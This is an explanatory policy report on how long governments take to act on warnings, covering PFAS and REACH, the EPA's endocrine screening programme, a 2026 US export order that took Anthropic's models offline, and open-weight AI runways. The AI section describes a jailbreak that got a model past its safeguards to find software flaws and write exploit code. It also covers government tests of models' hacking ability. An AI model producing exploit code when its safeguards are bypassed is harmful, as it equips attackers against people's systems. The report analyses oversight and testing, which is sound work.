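The slow response to PFAS resembles many older cases collected by the European Environment Agency. Its report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 case studies, including asbestos, PCBs and overfishing. A second volume in 2013 added 20 more, including leaded petrol and mercury poisoning in Minamata, Japan. Experts traced when someone first gave a credible warning, what was known at the time and when governments acted. In most cases, the warning came decades before an effective restriction.

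The EEA chose cases in which the harm turned out to be real. These cases show that governments can ignore good warnings for a long time, but they don't show how often early warnings are right. Critics of precautionary regulation, such as the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky in *But Is It True?* (1995), had argued that many environmental scares rested on weak evidence.

The 2013 volume tried to answer that criticism with a chapter by the environmental researchers Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. Hansen, Tickner and a colleague had searched the literature for cases that someone had called a false alarm, and found 88. They then compared each claim with the scientific evidence. Only four qualified as cases in which regulators had acted against a risk that proved to be absent or minor:

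- the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign in the United States
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on irradiated food
- the US response to southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

The other 84 cases fell into different categories. In some the risk was real, in others scientists had not settled the question, and in others no regulator had ever acted. Further cases involved a trade-off between two risks, or a claim that covered only one kind of harm.

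Four out of 88 is about 5%, but that figure doesn't measure how often restrictions turn out to be false alarms. The 88 cases are published allegations, and nobody knows the total number of restrictions needed to calculate a true rate. An unnecessary restriction on an obscure solvent, for example, may never be criticized in print, so it would not be counted.

The count of false alarms also depends on how they are defined. If scientists still disagree about a risk, the restriction may prove unnecessary. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create new dangers, so a restriction can do more harm than good even when the original risk is real. By that standard, some of the trade-offs would count as false alarms. The review shows that critics' best-known examples are weaker than they claimed, but it gives much less support to its broader conclusion that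 fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

### The abandoned revision of REACH

The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH, with plans to restrict more substances as whole groups and to require registration of some polymers. These changes would have addressed two of the weaknesses that PFAS exposed. After several postponements the Commission drafted a revision, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected it in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that the Commission would not propose a revision, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She argued that companies needed legal certainty.

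Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that the European chemical industry association, Cefic, and its German counterpart, VCI, supported the decision. Both had recently raised concerns about competitiveness. Industry argues that European producers pay for tests, registrations and applications that many foreign competitors avoid, and that the threat of future restrictions discourages investment. Recent closures of major chemical sites in Europe have eliminated an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 jobs, although high energy prices are also a major reason for the closures. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, found that commissioners held 93 meetings with industry and 14 with civil society.

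ECHA estimated in 2021 that recent restrictions would cost about €0.5 billion a year and bring health benefits of more than €2.1 billion, which suggests that they are worth their cost. The estimate leaves out what companies spend on registration, and ECHA was assessing a system it helps to run. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, but it is partly about slowness. A company that waits 11 years to learn whether it can keep using a chemical would also gain from a faster decision.

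In November 2026 EU ministers approved simpler labelling rules for chemicals and delayed revised rules on classification and labelling until January 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). The auditors want the Commission to speed up its decision on the PFAS proposal by 2027 and to shorten its procedures for harmful PFAS by 2029. Unless REACH is revised, the Commission will have to achieve most of those time savings under existing law.

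## Why has the US screened chemicals for hormonal effects since the 1990s with so few restrictions?

Hormones are chemical messengers that control processes such as growth, metabolism and reproduction. Endocrine disruptors are substances that interfere with hormones, for example by mimicking or blocking them, and even a small disturbance during pregnancy can cause lasting harm. In 1996 Congress ordered EPA to test all pesticides for such effects, and EPA created the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program two years later. The programme's first set of tests has produced results for only 52 chemicals, and no US restriction clearly resulted from it. The programme mostly stalled before it had finished assessing hazards, whereas European regulators often complete the assessment and then take years to restrict the substance.

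### What Congress required

The Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996 gave EPA three years to start a screening programme and four years to report to Congress. EPA met both deadlines. But the law set no date for finishing the tests, and EPA regards the programme as open-ended.

The law only required EPA to look for effects on people similar to those of estrogen, the main female sex hormone. On the advice of a committee that included industry and environmental groups, EPA added androgens (male sex hormones), thyroid hormones and effects on wildlife. The wider scope made scientific sense because harm to animals can give early warning of a risk to people, but it added a lot of work. EPA eventually counted about 10,000 chemicals within the programme's scope, including 1,315 pesticides.

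If testing shows that a substance has a hormonal effect on people, EPA must act "as appropriate" to protect public health. In *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), EPA notes that this provision doesn't itself give it the power to restrict anything, so it has to use other laws, mainly the one on pesticides. Under that law, the manufacturer must show that a pesticide is safe enough to stay on sale, whereas under the general chemicals law EPA had to prove that asbestos products posed an unreasonable risk. A heavy burden of proof on EPA therefore doesn't explain the lack of restrictions here.

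### What the two tiers of tests can show

The first tier has 11 tests, five on cells or other biological material and six on live animals. They show whether a chemical can interact with the estrogen, androgen or thyroid systems, but cannot establish that it harms people at the doses they encounter. For example, a chemical may attach to a hormone receptor in a laboratory dish but break down in the liver before it can attach to one in the body.

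The second tier measures harm at different doses, which EPA needs to set a safe limit. One such study exposes two generations of rats to a chemical and checks their fertility, sexual development and offspring. If a chemical passes these tests, that overrides a positive result from the first tier. The second-tier studies take longer and cost more, so EPA planned to require them only for chemicals flagged by the first tier.

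Manufacturers pay for both tiers. EPA sends a company an order listing the tests, and the company has them done and submits the results. EPA pays to develop the tests and review the data.

### Eleven years before the first order

The 1996 law called for "validated" tests, so EPA had to show that each test measured something relevant and gave consistent results in different laboratories. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024) lists two advisory panels on validation, formed in 2001 and 2004, and an outside review of the complete first tier in March 2008. EPA chose the first 67 chemicals in April 2009 and began issuing orders that October, eleven years after creating the programme.

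It published the results in June 2015. Together with figures from EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments*, they account for all 67:

| Outcome | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| Companies withdrew the chemical from pesticide use | 15 |
| No evidence of interaction with the three hormone systems | 20 |
| Possible interaction, but existing data showed no risk | 14 |
| Possible interaction, second-tier tests recommended | 18 |

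All 18 chemicals in the last group showed signs of interacting with the thyroid system, and most also with the other two hormone systems. EPA's scientists recommended 23 studies of them, 18 on wildlife and 5 on human health.

### What the Inspector General found in 2021

Six years later, EPA had not ordered any of the wildlife studies. EPA's Office of Inspector General (2021), in *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides*, also found that EPA had dropped three of the five human health studies and was still waiting for data from the other two.

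EPA had made even less progress on a second list of chemicals. A congressional committee had told it to publish the list by October 2010 and to issue 25 test orders a year from it. EPA published the list of 109 chemicals in June 2013 but had issued no test orders from it by February 2021. The number of registered pesticides had grown from 890 in 1999 to 1,315 in 2020, and that increase of 425 was eight times the number of chemicals EPA had screened.

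Staff blamed a lack of support from earlier leaders of EPA's chemical safety office. One said those leaders had told staff to treat the programme as if it had lost its funding, although Congress still funded it. The office had also begun to reassess the 2015 results using a new method that nobody outside had reviewed, and its draft concluded that no wildlife studies were necessary. It applied the method only to the 17 chemicals recommended for wildlife tests and not to the other 35, so the reassessment could only remove chemicals from the list. The Inspector General warned that this could look biased.

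EPA accepted all ten of the Inspector General's recommendations but rejected the charge that it had made no meaningful progress. It said it had used hormone-related effects in risk assessments for more than 100 pesticides and had collected data from cell tests on about 500.

### The lawsuit, the new plan and the position in 2026

In December 2022 the farmworkers' organisation Alianza Nacional de Campesinas (2022) and several other groups filed a *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* against EPA for failing to test all pesticides. In October 2023 EPA published a new plan to deal with effects on people first, concentrate on conventional pesticides, and use data that companies already submit for ordinary pesticide reviews.

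EPA sorted 403 review cases, each covering one or more related ingredients, by what it knew about their effects on estrogen and androgens:

| Group | Cases | Existing evidence | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data | 86 | A modern reproduction study | Decide without further estrogen or androgen tests |
| Group 1 | 30 | Computer models suggest activity | Demand data from spring 2024 |
| Group 2 | 126 | No results from the models | Look for other data first |
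| Group 3 | 161 | Models suggest no activity | Lowest priority |

The following month, slides in EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Update* (2023) listed the review of human effects as complete for all 52 original chemicals. EPA still recommended more wildlife tests for 17 of them and promised to deal with those later.

The parties settled the lawsuit in December 2024. Center for Food Safety's *EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine Disrupting Harms of Pesticides*, published when the agreement was still a proposal, reports that EPA must finish assessing 86 pesticides within ten years. EPA already had enough estrogen and androgen data for the same number of pesticides. If they are the same ones, the settlement's firmest commitment covers the pesticides that are easiest to assess.

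EPA sent demands for data on 24 of the Group 1 pesticides between September and November 2024, several months later than planned (EPA 2025). Companies could run the tests, cite existing studies or ask for a waiver. EPA has moved slowly on the other groups. Its *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists only one demand for data as of 31 March 2026, for the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. EPA had decided that three other entries already had sufficient data and that two were exempt, and it had moved one out of the group. The remaining entries, well over 200, had no recorded action.

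### Has the programme led to any restriction?

The best candidate for a restriction that came from the screening is DCPA, a weedkiller for crops such as broccoli and onions. EPA picked it as one of the 18 chemicals for second-tier tests in 2015, and banned its sale and use in August 2024 because of the danger to unborn children. However, in *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024), EPA traces the case to signs of thyroid effects in rats that it noted in 1999. In 2013, it used its ordinary powers under pesticide law to demand a thyroid study from the manufacturer, AMVAC, two years before the screening programme recommended the same type of study.

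AMVAC's study of DCPA was due in January 2016, but EPA did not threaten to suspend the product until April 2022. The study arrived that August. It found disturbed thyroid hormones in rat fetuses at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, while their mothers showed no harmful thyroid effects at ten times that dose. EPA estimated that some workers who handled DCPA were exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams.

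The decision delay was therefore 25 years from the signal in 1999. EPA took about 14 of those years to ask for the study, waited 9 for the result and needed 2 more to act on it. There was no implementation delay, because the order took effect as soon as EPA signed it. AMVAC then cancelled its remaining registrations. EPA described the suspension as its first emergency action of this kind in almost 40 years.

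The programme may have had more influence through the 15 chemicals that companies withdrew after receiving test orders. *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (Cowles and Dix, 2015) reports that these were eight pesticides, which their makers cancelled, and seven inert ingredients (substances added to a pesticide for purposes other than killing the pest). Some companies may have decided that a product did not earn enough to justify the tests. These withdrawals are a poor substitute for a restriction because they depended on a product's profits and happened before anyone knew whether it was harmful. The inert ingredients could also stay on sale for other uses.

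### Why screening led to so little action

The demand for validated tests explains much of the delay before 2009. It was reasonable, since unreliable tests would have produced false alarms and given companies an easy argument in court. In 2012 EPA began moving towards automated cell tests and computer models, but by 2023 it had validated models that could replace only 4 of the 11 first-tier tests.

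EPA had good reason to look for a faster way to screen chemicals. The first 52 took five years and eight months from the first test order to the published results. At that rate, screening 1,315 pesticides in batches of 52 would take more than 140 years. The faster models have already covered over 1,800 chemicals, but only for estrogen and androgen receptors, so they could not have detected DCPA's thyroid effects.

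The programme received about $7.5 million in the 2021 financial year and had roughly four full-time staff. EPA's budget officials thought the money could support at least seven, so lack of funds was not the only limit. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA employees, still considers resources a serious problem. It says in *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024) that setting priorities, demanding data and reviewing the results had overwhelmed the programme, and it broadly supports the narrower plan.

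In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, EPA blamed weak support from its leaders under the first Trump administration and the White House's repeated proposals to end the programme's funding. The Inspector General's interviews support the complaint about leadership. But EPA had issued no orders for chemicals on the second list in the three and a half years before Trump took office in 2017.

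The 1996 law does not specify what must follow a positive first-tier result, or by when. EPA's scientists could therefore recommend tests for 18 chemicals and then wait years for managers to decide. An automatic ban would have been a bad solution, because 32 of the 52 chemicals showed possible interactions and EPA judged that 14 of those posed no risk. A deadline for ordering the second-tier tests would have been easier to justify. The DCPA case suggests that such a deadline also needs a penalty, since AMVAC missed its deadline for the DCPA study by more than six years and delivered it four months after EPA threatened to suspend the product.

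EPA argues that its regular pesticide reviews already protect people from many hormonal effects. It normally limits exposure according to whichever harm appears at the lowest dose. If a pesticide damages the liver at 5 milligrams per kilogram and disrupts hormones at 50, a limit strict enough to protect the liver will also prevent the hormonal effect, even if EPA never labels the pesticide an endocrine disruptor. Through these reviews, EPA regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides on the basis of endocrine effects between August 1999 and September 2009.

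Counting only the restrictions that came from the screening programme therefore makes EPA look less active than it was. But this argument holds only if ordinary studies can detect hormonal effects at low doses. Tests on adult animals would have missed the harm DCPA does to fetuses. Of the 403 cases in the 2023 plan, 317 (79%) lacked a modern reproduction study. Ordinary pesticide review also does not address the 68 chemicals that EPA put on the second list because of concerns about drinking water.

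The most convincing explanation for what happened after 2015 is that EPA was not required to respond and leaders did not want to act. By then, EPA already had validated first-tier tests, positive results and the legal power to demand more data.

### The European alternative

In the European Union, a positive finding has a fixed consequence. A 2009 regulation bars approval of a pesticide ingredient whose hormone-disrupting properties may harm people, unless human exposure is negligible. Regulators can make a temporary exception for an ingredient that farmers need against a serious danger to crops. Under criteria that took effect in October 2018, regulators identify an ingredient as a hormone disruptor if they find a harmful effect, a hormonal mode of action, and a plausible link between the two.

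These criteria are "hazard-based", meaning they depend on what a substance can do rather than how much of it people encounter. If a pesticide disrupted hormones in rats at 100 milligrams per kilogram and farm workers absorbed 0.01, EPA would probably allow it because of the 10,000-fold margin, but the EU could still have to refuse approval. Critics regard such refusals as false alarms that deprive farmers of useful products. Supporters reply that safe doses are hard to establish for chemicals that disrupt hormones, especially during pregnancy.

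The EU was slow to put its rule into practice. The European Commission missed a December 2013 deadline to propose criteria, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that it had broken the law. Since the criteria took effect, hormonal effects have contributed to EU decisions to end approval of the fungicide mancozeb in 2020 and the weedkiller metribuzin in 2024. EPA had recommended second-tier thyroid tests for metribuzin in 2015. It put mancozeb in Group 3, its lowest priority, because it sorted the groups by estrogen and androgen activity. The European finding on mancozeb concerned thyroid effects, which EPA considers separately in its ordinary reviews.

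## Has a government yet restricted an AI model in response to a warning?

In June 2026, at most three days after a warning about two AI models, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led their developer, Anthropic, to take them offline worldwide. EPA, by comparison, took 25 years to ban the weedkiller DCPA after the first sign of harm. Anthropic could cut off access within hours because both models were hosted. As of early December 2026, no government was known to have restricted an open-weight model because of evidence about what it could do.

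Governments had already restricted AI services over privacy. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The 2026 order was different because it responded to a model's dangerous abilities.

### From a company's own limits to a government order

In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was too good at finding software security flaws for a wider release (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). By early June, about 200 firms had access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

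On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The indicator would be a model's hacking ability, measured with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed the threshold. Agencies had 60 days to set up the scheme, so it was not ready when the first dispute arose ten days after the signing. The order stated that nothing in its section on the scheme authorised mandatory licensing.

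Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos went only to selected partners, while Fable was open to the public and had extra safeguards. If a user asked Fable for risky help in cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model would answer instead. The government had tested Fable before its release and approved the launch, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

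At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

### What was the warning?

The signal was a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

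The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

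If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, so it would not meet a marginal-risk standard like NTIA's. But someone found it within three days of launch, which was a reason to fear a worse one, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a way to defeat a model's safeguards much more broadly.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because neither Amazon's report nor the government's assessment is public. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but did not explain how. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The government also published no threshold for how serious a jailbreak had to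 be to prompt a restriction.

It is unclear whether the jailbreak alone triggered the controls. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to them. Sacks said the company had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused and said officials had first called without giving details and asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

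Politics may also have played a part. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

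By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also raised more false alarms, blocking more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

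On the public evidence, the shutdown looks more like a false alarm than a justified restriction. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also asked the government to lift the controls. However, most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back online. Secret evidence might also support the government.

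Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

The scale could supply the missing threshold, although companies facing possible restrictions would be helping to write it.

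### How long each step took

The date of Amazon's discovery is not public, so the table combines the detection and decision delays. Neither can have been longer than three days.

| Step | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and decision | Release, 9 June | Commerce's letter, 12 June | 3 days |
| Implementation | Commerce's letter, 12 June | Worldwide shutdown, 12 June | Hours |
| Partial return of Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
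| End of the controls | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
| Return of both models | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |

The decision came about two months after Anthropic's April warning about Mythos Preview. Counting from that warning is a fairer measure of how long the government had known about this kind of danger, but Anthropic was already limiting access to that earlier model.

Even the fastest vaccine suspensions took longer. Germany suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine and the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's, each 45 days after authorisation. Vaccine regulators had to wait for people to fall ill, whereas a tester can find a jailbreak before anyone uses it to cause harm.

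The legal procedure was also much quicker than the one EPA had to follow for asbestos. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company immediately and without public consultation. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the legal process for notifying the public and consulting other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

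### Why the shutdown took only hours

Anthropic could disable the models quickly because it held the weights and did not have to recover copies from users. It could also install the new filter before restoring access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer that has published its weights cannot disable a model this way.

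The shutdown went further than the order required. Commerce had barred access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access too, including security specialists who used the models to find flaws in their own systems.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

US export rules cover sending controlled technology abroad and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Whether these rules apply to Anthropic's models depends on what the company supposedly exported.

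The law applies most naturally to a model's weights, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly, including some of the researchers needed to fix a security problem.

A second possibility is the model's answers, because export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items. Detailed instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Commerce's letter required a licence for the models themselves, regardless of what users asked them.

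The government's order therefore seems to depend on treating access as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch and gives several reasons:

- The department stated in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release.
- It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
- The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it.

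The government's best argument concerns "distillation", in which a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access might let a foreign company copy some of the model's abilities without obtaining the weights. The exclusion for object code weakens this argument, because that exclusion applies even when someone could extract the underlying technology with enough effort.

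In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Congress also doubted existing law covered it. Another difficulty is that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

Rozenshtein still considered the legal authority plausible, partly because the government might justify a complete ban on foreign access if Anthropic's filters could not stop dangerous answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the models became available again without a ruling on whether access was an export.

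### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public because the government had asked it to. The group had about 20 members, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* mentions no jailbreak or other specific failure behind the request. In OpenAI's tests, the most powerful version found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded the model remained below the "critical" threshold in its safety rules. The limited release was therefore closer to approval before release than to monitoring, though OpenAI said it had agreed voluntarily and did not want the process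 to become the "long-term default".

Critics say the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day of OpenAI's announcement. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary scheme in early August but kept it secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the scheme covered.

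The opposing view is based mainly on the text of the executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary oversight without formal licensing, and warns that it could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory system unless an existing or new law supported it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so without one.

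Both sides are partly right. No general law requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. The clearest test would be whether a developer could release a powerful model against the government's wishes without penalty.

Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law could keep much of the June order's speed while requiring the government to explain its evidence.

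### Has any government restricted open weights?

The United States has limited its use of Chinese open-weight models without banning them. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported bans on government purchases but no trade sanctions against the developers. Those developers were accused of copying American models through distillation, which is not evidence that their models are dangerous. On 4 November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) still treated a ban on open-weight models as hypothetical.

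China has come closer to controlling the release of weights. In July, officials discussed limits on foreign access to the country's best models with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos was one of the reasons. But by August the government had allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, although it could have stopped them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead the government to restrict such releases. He thinks officials are less likely to act out of fear that dissidents might use the models, because they already monitor the internet closely.

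In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. The controls would cover transferring a model or running it on servers abroad, but not foreign use through a website, an app or a direct connection to the developer's servers, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The American order in June did almost the opposite by restricting foreign use of models whose weights never left Anthropic's control.

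On 22 October, a social media account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. The two companies could continue as before, and the announcement did not link the decision to any test of their models' capabilities.

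## What carries over to open model weights, and what does not?

Open-weight models are easier to test than most medicines or chemicals and much harder to restrict. Any government can download one and measure what it can do, but it cannot recall the copies. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. That gap is shorter than the years that drug, bank and chemical regulators have often taken to get from a warning to a restriction.

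### Open weights compared with medicines, loans and chemicals

The table compares open-weight models with hosted models and with the things that older regimes regulate:

| | Can anyone observe use? | Can investigators trace harm to it? | Can a regulator stop supply? | Can anyone recall what is already out? | Does one government control the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and vaccines | Partly, from sales and health records | Often, if the harm is rare or quick | Yes | Unused stock only | Yes, within its own market |
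| Bank lending | Yes, banks report it | Yes, but often late | Yes, through capital rules | No, but borrowers repay loans | Mostly, except for foreign and non-bank lenders |
| Pathogen research | Partly, from grants and inspections | Sometimes | Yes, if it funds the work | Samples, but not published results | No |
| Industrial chemicals | Partly, from company data | Slowly | Yes | Unsold stock only | Yes, within its own market |
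| Hosted AI models | Yes, by the developer | Often | Yes, within hours | Nothing to recall | Usually |
| Open-weight models | Only on hosted services | Rarely | New releases only | No | No |

Drug agencies can use sales to estimate roughly how many people take a medicine. Download counts are a much worse guide to how many people use a model, because one copy may sit unused or serve thousands. Open-weight developers often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with their models, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

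Harm is harder to trace to an open-weight model than to a vaccine. A hospital can find out which vaccine a patient received and when, but the victim of a cyberattack can't see which model helped someone write it. Vaccine analysts could also compare six blood clots with the number they expected by chance, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many attacks of a given kind skilled people would have carried out without AI. Even if investigators recover the model, they may not know where it came from, because people alter models and train new ones on the output of existing ones. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard way.

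A government can forbid developers on its territory to publish weights, but anyone with an internet connection can still download a similar model from abroad. Unlike an imported shipment of a banned solvent, the download does not pass through customs.

**Recall.** Authorities can sometimes recall even something that copies itself. By the mid-1980s, only two laboratories still held the smallpox virus. The World Health Organization could write to the laboratories likely to have it, and most of them no longer needed it. But nobody has a list of the people who hold a model. Published weights are more like the H5N1 papers of 2012 or the PFAS already in soil and water, where authorities could restrict only what came next.

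Open weights remove one obstacle that chemical regulators faced. The EPA often lacked the evidence it needed to order safety tests, but anyone with enough computing power can test a published model without asking its developer.

### How long is the runway?

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest were suitable for a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest for a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The testers also told the models to attack a simulated company network. That attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, they found closed models with similar results and counted the months between the releases:

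| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Closest closed model on the simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The four-to-seven-month range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated attack, although AISI treats that test as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks.

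The gap in hacking ability had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Estimates for other abilities vary more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months. A 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited in *Beyond the Binary*, ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task. A comment that NTIA received the same year suggested about 18 months. These figures measure different things, so together they don't show a trend. But AISI's two estimates for hacking both come from its own tests, and they suggest that the gap has shrunk.

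If the clock starts when a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the time a government has to spare is:

*margin = runway − (detection delay + decision delay + implementation delay)*

If the three steps take a year in all, as in the earlier invented example, a government with an 18-month runway has six months to spare. With a seven-month runway it is five months late, and with a four-month runway it is eight months late.

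Real delays have often been longer:

| Case | From | To | Delay | Delay divided by a runway of 7 or 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | Trial results, March 2000 | Withdrawal, September 2004 | 54 months | 8 to 14 |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Findings on withdrawals, November 2021 | Failure before any enforcement, March 2023 | 16 months | 2 to 4 |
| PFOA in the EU | Candidate listing, June 2013 | Restriction takes effect, July 2020 | 85 months | 12 to 21 |

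The comparison is a little unfair to governments. Much of the delay over rofecoxib was spent finding out whether the drug caused heart attacks, and a test of hacking ability needs no such study. Governments can also act well within four months. US agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine 25 days after the first report, and the Commerce Department took at most three days to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. But in both cases, the suppliers could still stop supplying the product.

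### Why test closed models instead of waiting for harm?

If a government waits for an open-weight model to cause harm before restricting it, copies will already have spread by the time it acts. People must first download the model and misuse it, and then someone must notice the damage and trace it to the model.

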